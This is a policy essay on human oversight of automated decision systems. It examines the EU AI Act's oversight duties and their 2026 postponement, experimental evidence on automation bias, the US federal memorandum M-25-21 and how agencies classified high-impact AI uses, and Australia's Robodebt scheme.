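The last two items concern the overseer's power to act, and a provider can meet them with a button, provided the chain allows her to press it. The others concern her thinking. The item on automation bias looks the weakest because it requires only awareness, which did not protect the Louisiana lawyer or the doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI.

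The duty is also to *enable* oversight. A provider whose system gives overseers the right information and controls has a good argument that it has complied, even if most overseers miss most errors. However, Article 14 requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system, and it sets the aim of oversight as preventing or minimising risk. No court has yet had to decide how much weight to give "effectively", since the duty doesn't apply yet.

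The Act is more specific about software that identifies people remotely, for instance by matching faces in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. This is stricter than ordinary double reading in Sweden, where the two readings are not separate. But EU or national law can waive the requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match could be especially serious.

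### The Omnibus of July 2026

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July, a few days before the duties would have applied.

| | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
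| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The new dates also apply to deployers, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, still gave the same dates.

The Omnibus also allows the Commission to reduce duties for AI in products. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product law protects people at least as well as the Act does, and in those cases it may limit the Act's requirements, including those on risk management and human oversight. A hospital may therefore have to check both the Act and product law to find out what its mammography software must offer the radiologist.

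The Omnibus weakened Article 4, which has applied since February 2025 and so could not be postponed. Organisations previously had to do their best to ensure that staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Under the new text, they must take measures to "support the development" of AI literacy but need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. The legislators explain that strict duties did not suit every organisation and burdened small companies in particular.

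The practical loss may be small, because Article 26 still requires competent, trained overseers for high-risk systems, though only from December 2027. Until then, the sandwich chain's only duty under the Act to train its recruiter comes from the weakened Article 4, and a short online course would probably satisfy it.

### The standards and the argument over delay

The official case for delay is that companies lacked what they needed to comply. The Act's requirements are broad, and technical standards are supposed to turn them into specific steps. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, which the EU publishes for this purpose, is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. The standards were late, and many of the national authorities meant to enforce the Act were not in place on time. Parliament and Council concluded that keeping the August 2026 date risked a large rise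 in costs, though the regulation gives no figure.

The Commission also missed its February 2026 deadline for guidance on which systems count as high-risk, according to National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines*. Without that guidance, providers who were unsure whether the duties applied to them could hardly prepare.

To try to catch up, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC announced in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) that a standard could skip its final vote if the public enquiry went well, with comments from the enquiry held for the next version. They call this exceptional and temporary. Their draft on risk management, *AI Risk Management* (2026), went out for enquiry in May 2026. The draft on human oversight followed in the summer, and the German standards body took comments on it until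 7 October, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). That left about 14 months to revise, approve and publish the oversight standard before the first high-risk duties apply.

Rushing the standards also has drawbacks. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the drafting of AI standards more transparent, according to *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026). The standards will largely determine what "effective" oversight means for companies, but the people whom the systems rank and assess have little part in writing them.

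One argument against delay is that it leaves people unprotected in the meantime. In a joint opinion of January 2026, the EU's two data protection bodies expressed concern about postponing the core rules while AI was developing so quickly, and asked the legislators to keep any delay short. The effects also last longer than the 16 months. Under the Act's grace period, a type of high-risk system already on the market before the deadline can stay there without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design does not change significantly. The Omnibus confirms that the provider may keep selling new copies. A provider that launches CV software in November 2027 could therefore still be selling the same version years later, without following the rules that apply to a competitor who launched in January 2028. The original Act gave systems meant for public authorities until August 2030 to comply.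 Software makers change their products often, which should limit the problem, but the rule gives an advantage to those who leave their products unchanged.

The missing standards are also a better excuse for providers than for deployers. DIN describes the draft standard on human oversight as primarily for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. The sandwich chain doesn't need a technical standard to give a recruiter training, the authority to overrule the software and enough time to do so. The EU could have kept the original date for those duties and postponed the rest, although without national authorities nobody would have enforced them.

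### Green's objection

The more basic objection is that people can't provide the oversight that laws like this one require. Ben Green reached this conclusion in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) after comparing 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms with research on how people behave when they work with algorithms.

He argues that such policies not only fail but also do harm, because they legitimise the algorithms they were meant to restrain. An agency that wants to use a flawed or controversial algorithm can point to the official who reviews its output. This gives the public a false sense of security, lets the agency and the vendor shift responsibility to that official, and draws attention away from whether the agency should use the algorithm at all.

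The AI Act is less exposed to this than a rule that only requires a person in the loop. Human oversight comes on top of requirements for accuracy, data quality and risk management, and Article 14 presents it as a measure for the risks that remain despite those other requirements. But the provider may still count on the overseer when it calculates residual risk. Suppose the CV software ranks 50 of every 1,000 qualified applicants far too low. The provider may assume, without ever having measured it, that recruiters will catch 60% of these errors, and may judge the remaining 20 wrongful rejections acceptable. If recruiters catch only 10%, 45 applicants are wrongly rejected.

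*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) argues that organisations can keep nominal human oversight while losing the capacity to scrutinise the machine's recommendations. Reviewers may lack time, evidence or authority, and the records of their decisions look the same either way. The paper is a perspective piece and does not estimate how common this is.

Green would replace human oversight with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. The public would then review and approve the plan before the agency could adopt the algorithm. Public review suits a welfare office better than a sandwich chain, which has no electorate and would not publish its hiring methods, but the demand for evidence applies to both.

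### A recruiter with a ranked list

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), by Sarah Sterz and co-authors from computer science, philosophy, psychology and law, sets out more precisely what an overseer needs. It argues that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), by Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, summarises these as causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Suppose 200 people apply to manage a sandwich shop. Software ranks them, a recruiter reads the top 20 CVs, and the other 180 get an automatic rejection.

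Causal power means that she can intervene and prevent the harm. She has some, because she can strike a weak applicant from the top 20. But if the rejection emails go out before she opens the list, she cannot prevent wrongful rejections, the errors that matter most to the applicants. Holding the emails until she has finished would fix this with almost no downside.

Epistemic access means knowing enough to recognise a risk and deal with it. The recruiter has little of it here, even if she is excellent at her job. She can't notice a good applicant in 140th place because she never sees that CV. Discrimination is even harder for her to see. Suppose half the applicants are women, as well qualified as the men. If the software puts 8 women and 12 men in the top 20, she has no reason for alarm, because a fair selection would include 8 women or fewer about one time in four. Over ten such vacancies,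 the list would contain 80 women and 120 men, a gap that chance would produce only about once in 500 times. Somebody who looks at the totals can detect this pattern, but a recruiter who checks one vacancy at a time probably can't.

Self-control means that the overseer is in charge of what she does and is not, for example, exhausted. Faas and colleagues ran workshops that illustrate how workload affects this. They asked computer scientists and psychologists to oversee an AI that had graded student tests, with 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches that directed their effort, such as working out where the AI was weak or concentrating on borderline grades. The study did not establish which approach caught the most errors, but it suggests that telling a tired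 expert to review everything is a poor use of her effort.

Having fitting intentions means that she wants to do the job properly. If her employer evaluates her by how quickly she fills vacancies, every low-ranked applicant she moves up counts against her.

The Act covers these conditions unevenly. It requires that the overseer can override the system, that she understands it and that the deployer gives her authority and training. It hardly addresses her motives, unless one reads them into the "necessary support" that the deployer must provide. An employer could therefore comply with almost all of Articles 14 and 26 while paying its recruiters to agree with the software.

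The four conditions are better for finding faults than for certifying that there are none. They have no thresholds, so an employer can't use them to determine how much knowledge or rest is enough. A recruiter may also seem to meet all four and still defer to the ranking out of habit, and experiments are needed to find out whether she does.

### What experiments found

The largest review of people and AI working together is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They collected 370 comparisons from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how well people alone, AI alone, and the two together performed.

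On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The losses occurred in decision-making tasks. Tasks that involved creating something, such as a text, went significantly better.

The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with:

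| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Recognising fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying photographs of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People who were better than the AI at identifying birds could tell when to trust it, but people who could barely spot a fake review couldn't tell when the AI was wrong either, so their changes made its answers worse, as the careless reviewer's did in the first section. An overseer is therefore most useful where she is better at the task than the system, which will become less common as AI improves.

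Newer AI has not obviously changed this. In a trial published in the same month as the review, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult cases to diagnose. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those with only conventional resources scored 74%, but the difference was not reliable. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the conventional group.

Article 14 mentions interpretation tools, but Vaccaro and colleagues found that having the AI explain its answers or state its confidence made no significant difference. Kasneci and Kasneci cite several studies, some from 2025, in which people often accepted wrong recommendations and explanations did not reliably help.

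These results count against synergy, Gaube and colleagues' most ambitious aim for oversight. They count less against Article 14, which is meant to reduce serious harms rather than maximise accuracy. Also, in most of the experiments, people took advice from an AI on single cases, which is only part of what an overseer does.

An experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, is closer to the law's purpose. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI. Some used a generic AI whose recommendations were discriminatory, and others used an AI that the researchers had programmed to be fair.

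The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. With the fair AI, their choices were less biased by gender, but their own prejudices still affected the results. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and they lacked guidance on when to override the AI.

Bias in a ranked list is hard to see because a biased recommendation usually names a plausible applicant, and the professional can't tell that the software would have ranked a woman higher if she were a man. No real applicant lost a job in the experiment, and professionals might take more care when one could, but more care alone would not make the bias visible. The duties to test the software and correct its data will therefore probably do more against discrimination than the duty to oversee single decisions.

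### Testing the overseer

One can reply to Green that the experiments tested particular oversight arrangements, many of them poor, and that better ones exist. In Malmö, expert radiologists with time to look overruled most of the software's most serious alarms. An organisation can design its oversight and then test that design as it would test the software.

The sandwich chain could test its recruiters by adding invented applications to their lists, including some that the software ranks far too low. Airports similarly test baggage screeners by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of harmless bags. The test would measure *c* and *f* from the first section, which here are the share of planted errors that recruiters correct and the share of correct rankings that they wrongly change.

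The catch rate is fairly easy to measure. With 100 planted errors, the chain could estimate it to within about 10 percentage points either way. The rate of spoiled rankings is harder to measure because it should be very low. Telling 1% from 2%, the difference between a useful reviewer and a harmful one in the earlier example, would take about 2,000 correctly ranked applications. One shop can't collect that many, but a chain could pool data from its recruiters over a year, and a provider could pool data from its customers.

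To test for discrimination, the chain could plant pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name, with one ranked well below the other, and see whether recruiters close the gap or widen it. It should also give the person who reviews the totals a month of records containing a known disparity, and see whether she notices it and whether anyone then suspends the software.

A catch rate is hard to interpret without a comparison. The chain could compare its current procedure with the software alone, and with a procedure in which the recruiter ranks a sample of CVs before seeing the software's list. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that reviewers justify important decisions in their own words and take an extra step before high-impact actions. Both measures take time, and a test would show whether they catch enough additional errors to make up for it.

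Such a test would have to run under the normal workload, because recruiters with time to spare will do much better than recruiters working to a deadline. They would also have to know that tests happen, but not which applications are planted. Even then, the test would measure only how well they catch the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant.

The Act does not expressly require any of this, but its provisions allow for it. Article 9 already requires providers to test against thresholds set in advance, and those thresholds could include how many errors a typical overseer catches. Article 14 lets the provider specify measures for the deployer to take, and Article 26 obliges the deployer to follow the instructions for use. A provider could therefore tell its customers to test their overseers every few months and limit the number of cases each one handles. Unless the new standards require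 every provider to do this, it would have little commercial reason to do so, since a competitor could ask less of its customers.

If the overseers fail the test and a better design doesn't help, the provider should judge the residual risk as if there were no human oversight, which for the worst systems would mean not selling them.

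## The United States government's rule to comply or stop using AI

While the European Union postponed its duties for high-risk AI, the US government held its own agencies to an earlier deadline of 3 April 2026. By then, each agency had to have seven minimum practices in place for its riskiest uses of AI, or stop those uses. The rule comes from memorandum M-25-21, which Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), sent to the heads of all executive agencies on 3 April 2025. OMB is the part of the President's office that oversees how agencies are run.

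The memorandum is mainly an order to use more AI. Vought (2025), in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, tells agencies to remove unnecessary requirements, publish strategies for adopting AI and appoint a chief AI officer to promote it. They must also treat governance as an "enabler of effective and safe innovation". In practice, the memorandum concentrates safeguards on a small class of uses and lets officials well below the top accept the risk. For example, an agency needs none of the seven practices for a chatbot that summarises meetings, but it must stop using a benefits system it can't make safe.

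The memorandum replaced one from the Biden administration and kept many of its safeguards, so agencies had been working on similar requirements since March 2024. It doesn't cover national security systems, and intelligence agencies don't have to follow the seven practices. It also gives the public no rights, so someone whom an AI system wrongly flags for fraud can't sue an agency for ignoring the memorandum, though other laws may help.

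### How a use becomes high-impact

An agency classifies each use of AI rather than each product, so the same chatbot could be high-impact when used to judge asylum claims but not when used to draft letters.

A use is high-impact if the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests, including people's civil rights, privacy, health and safety, and their access to jobs, credit, housing and government services. Vought also lists 15 groups of purposes that agencies must presume to be high-impact, such as medical diagnosis, face recognition by police, fraud detection in government services and the hiring of federal staff.

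An official may conclude that a listed use doesn't meet the definition. The official must then document this decision for the chief AI officer, who can reverse it at any time, and the agency must publish a summary with its reasons.

Adding a human reviewer doesn't by itself exempt a use. Suppose software scores loan applications and a loan officer makes the final decision. If she almost always follows the score, it is a principal basis for the decision even though she signs it. Under a footnote in the memorandum, however, AI can be part of such a process without being high-impact if the decision doesn't really rest on its output. For example, the officer might use software only to find the tax return among 60 scanned pages, then judge the applicant's income herself. Most disputes since April 2025 have been about uses that fall between these two.

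### Seven practices and a signature

| Practice | What the agency must do for a high-impact use |
|---|---|
| Testing | Test the system before use and plan for its risks, if necessary by querying a product whose code the vendor keeps secret |
| Impact assessment | Complete a written assessment before use and update it periodically |
| Monitoring | Keep testing and reviewing the system for harm and for changes, where feasible |
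| Training | Train and assess operators on the specific system |
| Human oversight | Provide suitable oversight and accountability, with a fail-safe when practicable |
| Appeals | Give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate |
| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, where appropriate |

The seven practices are mandatory, unlike NIST's framework, but phrases such as "where feasible" and "when appropriate" leave agencies plenty of discretion over four of them.

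The impact assessment comes closest to forcing a decision. The agency must compare the AI with its existing process, describe the data and costs, and explain how using or not using AI could affect privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system then looks for gaps. The reviewer's comments go into the file and to the person who accepts the risk, who must sign.

A signature prevents anyone from later claiming they thought a colleague was responsible. The independent reviewer is in a weaker position because they can only comment and they work for the same agency. Vought also wants risk accepted at the "lowest appropriate level", ideally by an official who answers for the programme's results. This official knows the work but may also be the person who most wants the system to start on time. NIST assigns risk decisions to an organisation's executives, who are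 further from the work but also less invested in the start date.

None of the practices requires a person in the loop. In another footnote, Vought gives the example of a safety mechanism that must act immediately to prevent harm, which makes waiting for human approval impracticable. The agency must still work out what oversight suits such a mechanism. If a system closes a gas valve when it detects a leak, for example, an engineer could test the sensors every month and investigate each shutdown.

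### Pilots, waivers and the duty to stop

An agency can run a pilot without following the minimum practices. The pilot must be limited in scale and duration, the chief AI officer must certify it, and people should be able to opt out when possible. The agency should still apply the practices where practicable. The memorandum sets no maximum number of months or users, so the agency has to decide when a pilot has become ordinary use.

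The chief AI officer can also waive one or more practices for a particular system, but must find in writing that following them would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. A weather agency might argue, for example, that taking a flood-warning system offline for tests during the storm season would endanger more people than skipping the tests. The chief AI officer can't delegate the decision and must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and reconfirm it every year. The agency must publish a summary.

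An agency must safely discontinue any high-impact use of AI that falls short of the minimum practices, unless it has a waiver or the use is a pilot. These practices are mostly procedural, so an agency can meet them with a mediocre system if it has tested and assessed the system and signed for the risk. Vought separately requires a plan for discontinuing high-impact AI that doesn't perform at "an appropriate level", but the agency chooses that level.

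### What agencies did at the deadline

Each agency must publish an inventory of its AI uses every year. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted more than 3,600 uses in the 2025 inventories, including 445 that agencies classed as high-impact. The inventories lacked some of the required information about safeguards for more than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation. Some of these safeguards may have existed without being reported, but most agencies evidently still had work to do, at least on their documentation.

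In April 2026 the federal technology news site FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. Its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* combines their answers with their updated inventories.

| Department or agency | Position shortly after 3 April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Documented the practices for 90 high-impact uses in operation; retired four others or moved them back to development |
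| Labor | Listed one high-impact use; said it had paused or discontinued any that fell short |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but had not finished the monitoring plan or the independent review |
| State | Retired one high-impact use; gave no information about appeals for the other two |
| Energy | Reclassified two uses as not high-impact |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Reclassified one use; had not met all requirements for another that was in operation |
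| Health and Human Services, Homeland Security, Justice, Commerce, Transportation | Published no update and did not answer |

Veterans Affairs has the best result in the table. Its 90 uses include software that helps review colonoscopies and breast examinations, and the evidence in the section on Sweden is a good reason to test and monitor such software. The department also changed the status of four systems, which suggests that the deadline had some effect. But it filled in the inventory itself, and readers can't tell from a completed entry how good the testing was or how many errors the reviewers catch.

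The two uses that Energy reclassified were Microsoft's Copilot assistants at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. These are general office tools, so the new classification may well be right. But the case shows that an agency can meet the deadline by reclassifying a use, without adding any safeguards, because the seven practices then no longer apply.

The EPA's unfinished system is harder to excuse, since the memorandum required the agency to complete the practices, obtain a waiver or stop using the system. Few agencies seem to have used waivers. FedScoop describes one, for a tool that searches documents at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The Department of Energy waived the tool's independent review, even though it classed the tool as not high-impact and so needed no waiver.

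According to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation*, the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration later audited five high-impact systems that help the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, select its workload. Two had no documented impact assessment, and the IRS had assessed the other three under older guidance. The IRS had records of data-quality testing for only one of the five. Staff said they had checked the data for all five, but the web page for the data warehouse that supplied the data advised users not to rely on it in place of the original data systems for operational decisions.

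Five systems are too few to estimate compliance across the government. The IRS agreed to finish the missing assessments by November 2026, seven months after the deadline to finish them or stop using the systems. Continuing may have been sensible, because switching off a system that helps allocate tax cases could disrupt the work more than a missing document does. In that case, the chief AI officer could have issued a waiver under the memorandum, which would have required the IRS to explain publicly why it was continuing.

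### Homeland Security and Mobile Fortify

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) missed the deadline while using some of the government's most sensitive systems. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* reports that 86 of the 238 uses in DHS's January 2026 inventory were for law enforcement, and that DHS classed 35 of those as high-impact. The department's inspector general also noted in February 2025 that DHS had initially left 66 uses out of its mandatory reporting, including a face-recognition system at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE).

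One of the most controversial systems is Mobile Fortify, an app that compares an agent's photograph of someone's face with a database to confirm the person's identity. DHS classed the app as high-impact, and having an agent in the loop to read the result doesn't exempt it. The agent also provides little protection against a wrong match. An agent has little to check the match against if the person has no documents, and automation bias may lead the agent to believe the app over any documents the person does have. An appeal is of limited use to someone already in detention. The EU's AI Act normally requires a second person to confirm a match, but the memorandum doesn't.

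DHS published its update in July. A long partial government shutdown had limited its work in the spring, but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, told FedScoop that this was no excuse because everyone knew the deadline was coming. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*, the department had by then filled in most of the missing information about its high-impact uses. It had also changed the status of several:

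- Customs and Border Protection (CBP) downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers. It gave no reason and deleted what it had previously written about safeguards.
- ICE moved a licence-plate reader back to a pilot, which exempts it from the minimum practices, although the tool had been operational since September 2025.
- ICE listed a translation tool for immigration interviews as in use since June 2025. The earlier inventory had described it as not yet deployed.
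- The Transportation Security Administration raised a screening tool to high-impact but said that an appeal process was "not applicable". Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil-liberties organisation, warned that the tool could lead to someone being stopped from travelling or detained.
- ICE retired its "Hurricane Score", which since 2019 had rated non-citizens from 1 to 5 on how likely they were to abscond. It also retired a tool for screening CVs after at most six months of use.

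Mobile Fortify is not among the changes that FedScoop describes, so DHS probably kept the app in use as a high-impact system.

The rule's most likely successes are the retirements, especially that of the Hurricane Score, which had affected people for seven years. But the rule may not have caused them. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings guessed that the score hadn't helped ICE as intended. The return of the licence-plate reader to a pilot looks worse for the rule. ICE had marked all of the tool's safeguards as "in progress". Instead of finishing them or giving up the tool, ICE moved it into a category that doesn't require them. The memorandum allows this only if the pilot is small and short, and nothing in the inventory suggested that it was.

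### Agencies that classify their own uses

All of these duties depend on how each agency classifies its own AI uses, and agencies classify very differently. High-impact uses make up 59% of the inventory at Veterans Affairs, 36% at Justice and 23% at DHS. At Health and Human Services, they make up less than 1% (two out of nearly 450), according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’*

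One of the uses that Health and Human Services left out concerns children who arrived in the country without a parent. The department receives hundreds of "notice of concern" forms a day about the safety of children it has released from its care, and it has a backlog. In 2024 it described an AI tool that would recommend which forms staff should deal with first, and classed it as safety-impacting. The 2025 inventory has a very similar entry that mentions only extracting data and checking that forms are complete. The department concluded that this output was not a principal basis for any decision.

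Even if a caseworker makes every decision herself, the AI can still affect how long a child waits. If it fails to extract a sentence about violence from a long form, the caseworker sees an unremarkable record and opens another one first.

Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, proposes a simpler test in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. She would ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. This test would be easier to apply and harder to evade, but it would also cover the software that finds the tax return among the scanned pages. Agencies would need lighter duties for such tools, or their few reviewers would spend their time on harmless ones.

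Brookings could trace just over 200 of the AI uses that agencies had labelled as risky in 2024, and about 85% of those kept an equivalent label in 2025. The other 32 lost it, including nine law-enforcement uses at the Department of Justice, some of which help the FBI sort through threats. Agencies justified more than half of the 32 removals by saying that the AI was not a principal basis for a decision. Another eight uses gained the label.

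In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, published the most detailed defence of a narrow reading. OPM's *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee* says that hiring takes too long, at 87 days on average, and that agencies had been "overly cautious" about the high-impact standard. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, OPM's director, Kupor (2026), says that under certain conditions several common uses are typically not high-impact. These include screening CVs, proposing whom to reject as unqualified and even ranking candidates.

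His main condition is that an official reviews the applicant's own documents and would reach the same result from them. In his view, the use is exempt because the official's independent judgment supplies the reason for the decision, not because a human is present. If officials simply approve in practice what the AI produces, the agency must treat the use as high-impact.

This is a stricter test than many agencies seem to have applied, but it is partly circular. The exemption frees an agency from the memorandum's duty to test and monitor the system, but the agency can't know whether it qualifies without testing how officials behave. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment also had the final say, and they didn't stop the AI's discrimination. Kupor partly addresses this by asking for quality checks on samples, and for a new classification if audits show that the review isn't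 working. OPM also intends to look at AI when it oversees agencies' hiring. These measures don't specify how many of the AI's errors officials must catch.

The condition also uses up much of the time the AI is supposed to save. If 300 people apply for a job and a proper reading takes 10 minutes each, reading them all takes 50 hours. An official who spends one minute on each AI summary finishes in 5 hours, but saves the other 45 by skipping the independent review on which the exemption depends. A summary with links to the right passages could shorten a proper reading to perhaps 4 minutes, or 20 hours in total, which still saves 30 hours. An agency that reports a much larger saving should probably class the use as high-impact.

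In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal* (2026), Quinn Anex-Ries, a policy analyst at CDT, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected that summaries and recommendations about a candidate will influence the result even if an official decides. He also pointed out that the high-impact label only adds safeguards and doesn't forbid a tool. Kupor agrees that the label isn't a ban, which makes it less clear why agencies should try so hard to avoid it, though the likely reason is to save staff time.

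Some agencies say they no longer have enough staff even for the review. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports an October speech by Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager at the Department of Agriculture. He said that after the cuts, "we just don't have the resources anymore" for a human in the loop. He would let AI agents do the work and report back, with minimal privileges and on networks that the department monitors continuously. The memorandum can accommodate this because it requires only suitable oversight. But an agency that used his approach for a decision about people couldn't claim that an official reviews each case independently, so it would have to class the use as high-impact. Rojas was giving his own view at a conference where a CBP official argued for keeping humans in the loop.

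### Publication as a check

Defenders of self-classification can reply that agencies do it in public. Agencies must publish each waiver and each decision that a presumed high-impact use is not high-impact, with reasons, so outsiders can object. Publication has had some effect. Outsiders know that CBP deleted its account of the safeguards only because the earlier inventory was public, and Brookings used the inventories to count the downgrades.

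The check covers only what agencies disclose. The Department of Justice says its inventory is incomplete because it has withheld some information under existing laws and policies, according to FedAgent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications*. Anex-Ries complained that Health and Human Services justified its decisions in about two sentences, and CBP gave no justification. Inventories are also annual, so a system can operate for many months before anyone outside the agency hears of it.

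The Small Business Administration left out a system that its inspector general considers high-impact. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) describes a pilot for detecting fraud in pandemic loans, for which the agency had signed a $300,000 contract with the software company Palantir. Managers told the inspector general that the pilot was not high-impact, even though the model might flag loans as fraudulent. Because fraud detection is on the memorandum's list, they had to at least document that conclusion. The agency has since accepted a recommendation to improve how it identifies high-impact uses, and by July it was expanding its work with Palantir.

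In this case and at the IRS, an inspector general with access to staff and files found information that a reader could not have learned from the inventory. The 2025 inventories across the government contain only 110 uses that agencies had presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not. Inspectors general could examine all of them in a year. They could also look for uses missing from the inventories, which would take longer but would probably reveal the most serious problems.

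Canada makes the human role depend on a system's impact score. The Treasury Board's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect in 2019, covers systems that assist an official's judgment as well as those that replace it, so a department can't avoid the rules by arguing that the AI is not a principal basis for the decision. The department answers a questionnaire about the decision, the people affected and the data, and the score places the system on one of four impact levels. The system may decide without direct human involvement at the lower two levels, but a person must make the final decision at the upper two. Departments must publish the results of the assessment. These rules are clearer than a requirement for "suitable" oversight, and they reserve human attention for the cases with the greatest impact. However, departments assess their own systems, and an official who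 has to make the final decision can defer to the machine as easily as officials elsewhere can.

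## Two welfare systems, in Australia and Amsterdam

Welfare agencies also use automation to look for people who receive more than the law allows, and a mistake can leave a poor family in debt. Australia ran one such system, Robodebt, for more than four years despite repeated warnings that it was unlawful. Amsterdam spent about as long on its system, Smart Check, and dropped it after trying it on real applicants for a few months, although no rule like the US duty to discontinue required the city to do so.

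### How income averaging creates a debt

Australia's Department of Human Services developed Robodebt, and the government adopted it as a budget measure in 2015. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, explains that the scheme was meant to recover supposed overpayments going back to the financial year 2010–11.

Australians on benefits had to report their income every fortnight, because each fortnight's benefit depended on it. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare* describes how the department compared these reports with pay data from the tax office. The tax data covered longer periods, typically a year, so the system spread the total evenly and treated the average as the person's real pay in every fortnight.

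Suppose a shop worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and receives a benefit of A$600 a fortnight. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight. Her pay for the year is A$26,000, or an average of A$1,000 a fortnight.

| While she is on benefits | What happened | What averaging assumes |
|---|---:|---:|
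| Pay per fortnight | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | A$600 | A$150 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | A$7,800 | A$1,950 |
| Apparent overpayment | A$0 | A$5,850 |

She reported everything correctly and owes nothing, but the system concludes that she owes A$5,850.

Averaging is reliable only when pay is steady. People who claim benefits for part of a year usually do so because their pay has changed, so the method was least reliable for the people it was used on. In her preface, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes called averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology".

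### The missing check and the burden of proof

Before Robodebt, a compliance officer looked into a mismatch with the tax data and could ask the employer for pay records before deciding whether the person owed anything. Robodebt removed that step for most people. The system sent them a letter asking them to explain the mismatch, and if they did not reply or could not supply fortnightly figures, it calculated a debt from the average. According to The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’*, the debt notices went out "without human oversight".

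This also reversed the burden of proof. A government that claims a debt should have to prove it, but these people had to disprove it. Someone who received a letter in late 2016 about 2010–11 needed payslips at least five years old, perhaps from a shop that had since closed. The department had legal powers to get such records from employers, but the recipient did not.

Having officers check each notice was expensive, so removing the check was attractive. By Christmas 2016 the department was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*. If an officer needed two hours to check each one, the work would have taken more than 1,000 full-time staff.

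### Warnings, findings and compensation

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that using averages in this way would be unlawful without new legislation. Once the scheme was running, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled against averaging in many cases. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the scheme continued despite these decisions and several inquiries by oversight agencies.

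The tribunal could cancel one person's debt but could not stop the scheme. The department accepted individual defeats and kept using the same method for everyone else. People who could have stopped the scheme did not act on these repeated defeats. A stop rule could have forced them to, for instance by requiring a pause once the tribunal had rejected ten debts calculated by income averaging.

The government stopped using averaging as the sole basis for debts in November 2019, when it conceded in a Federal Court case that the debt of one recipient, Deanna Amato, was invalid. By then, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*, it had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,000 each.

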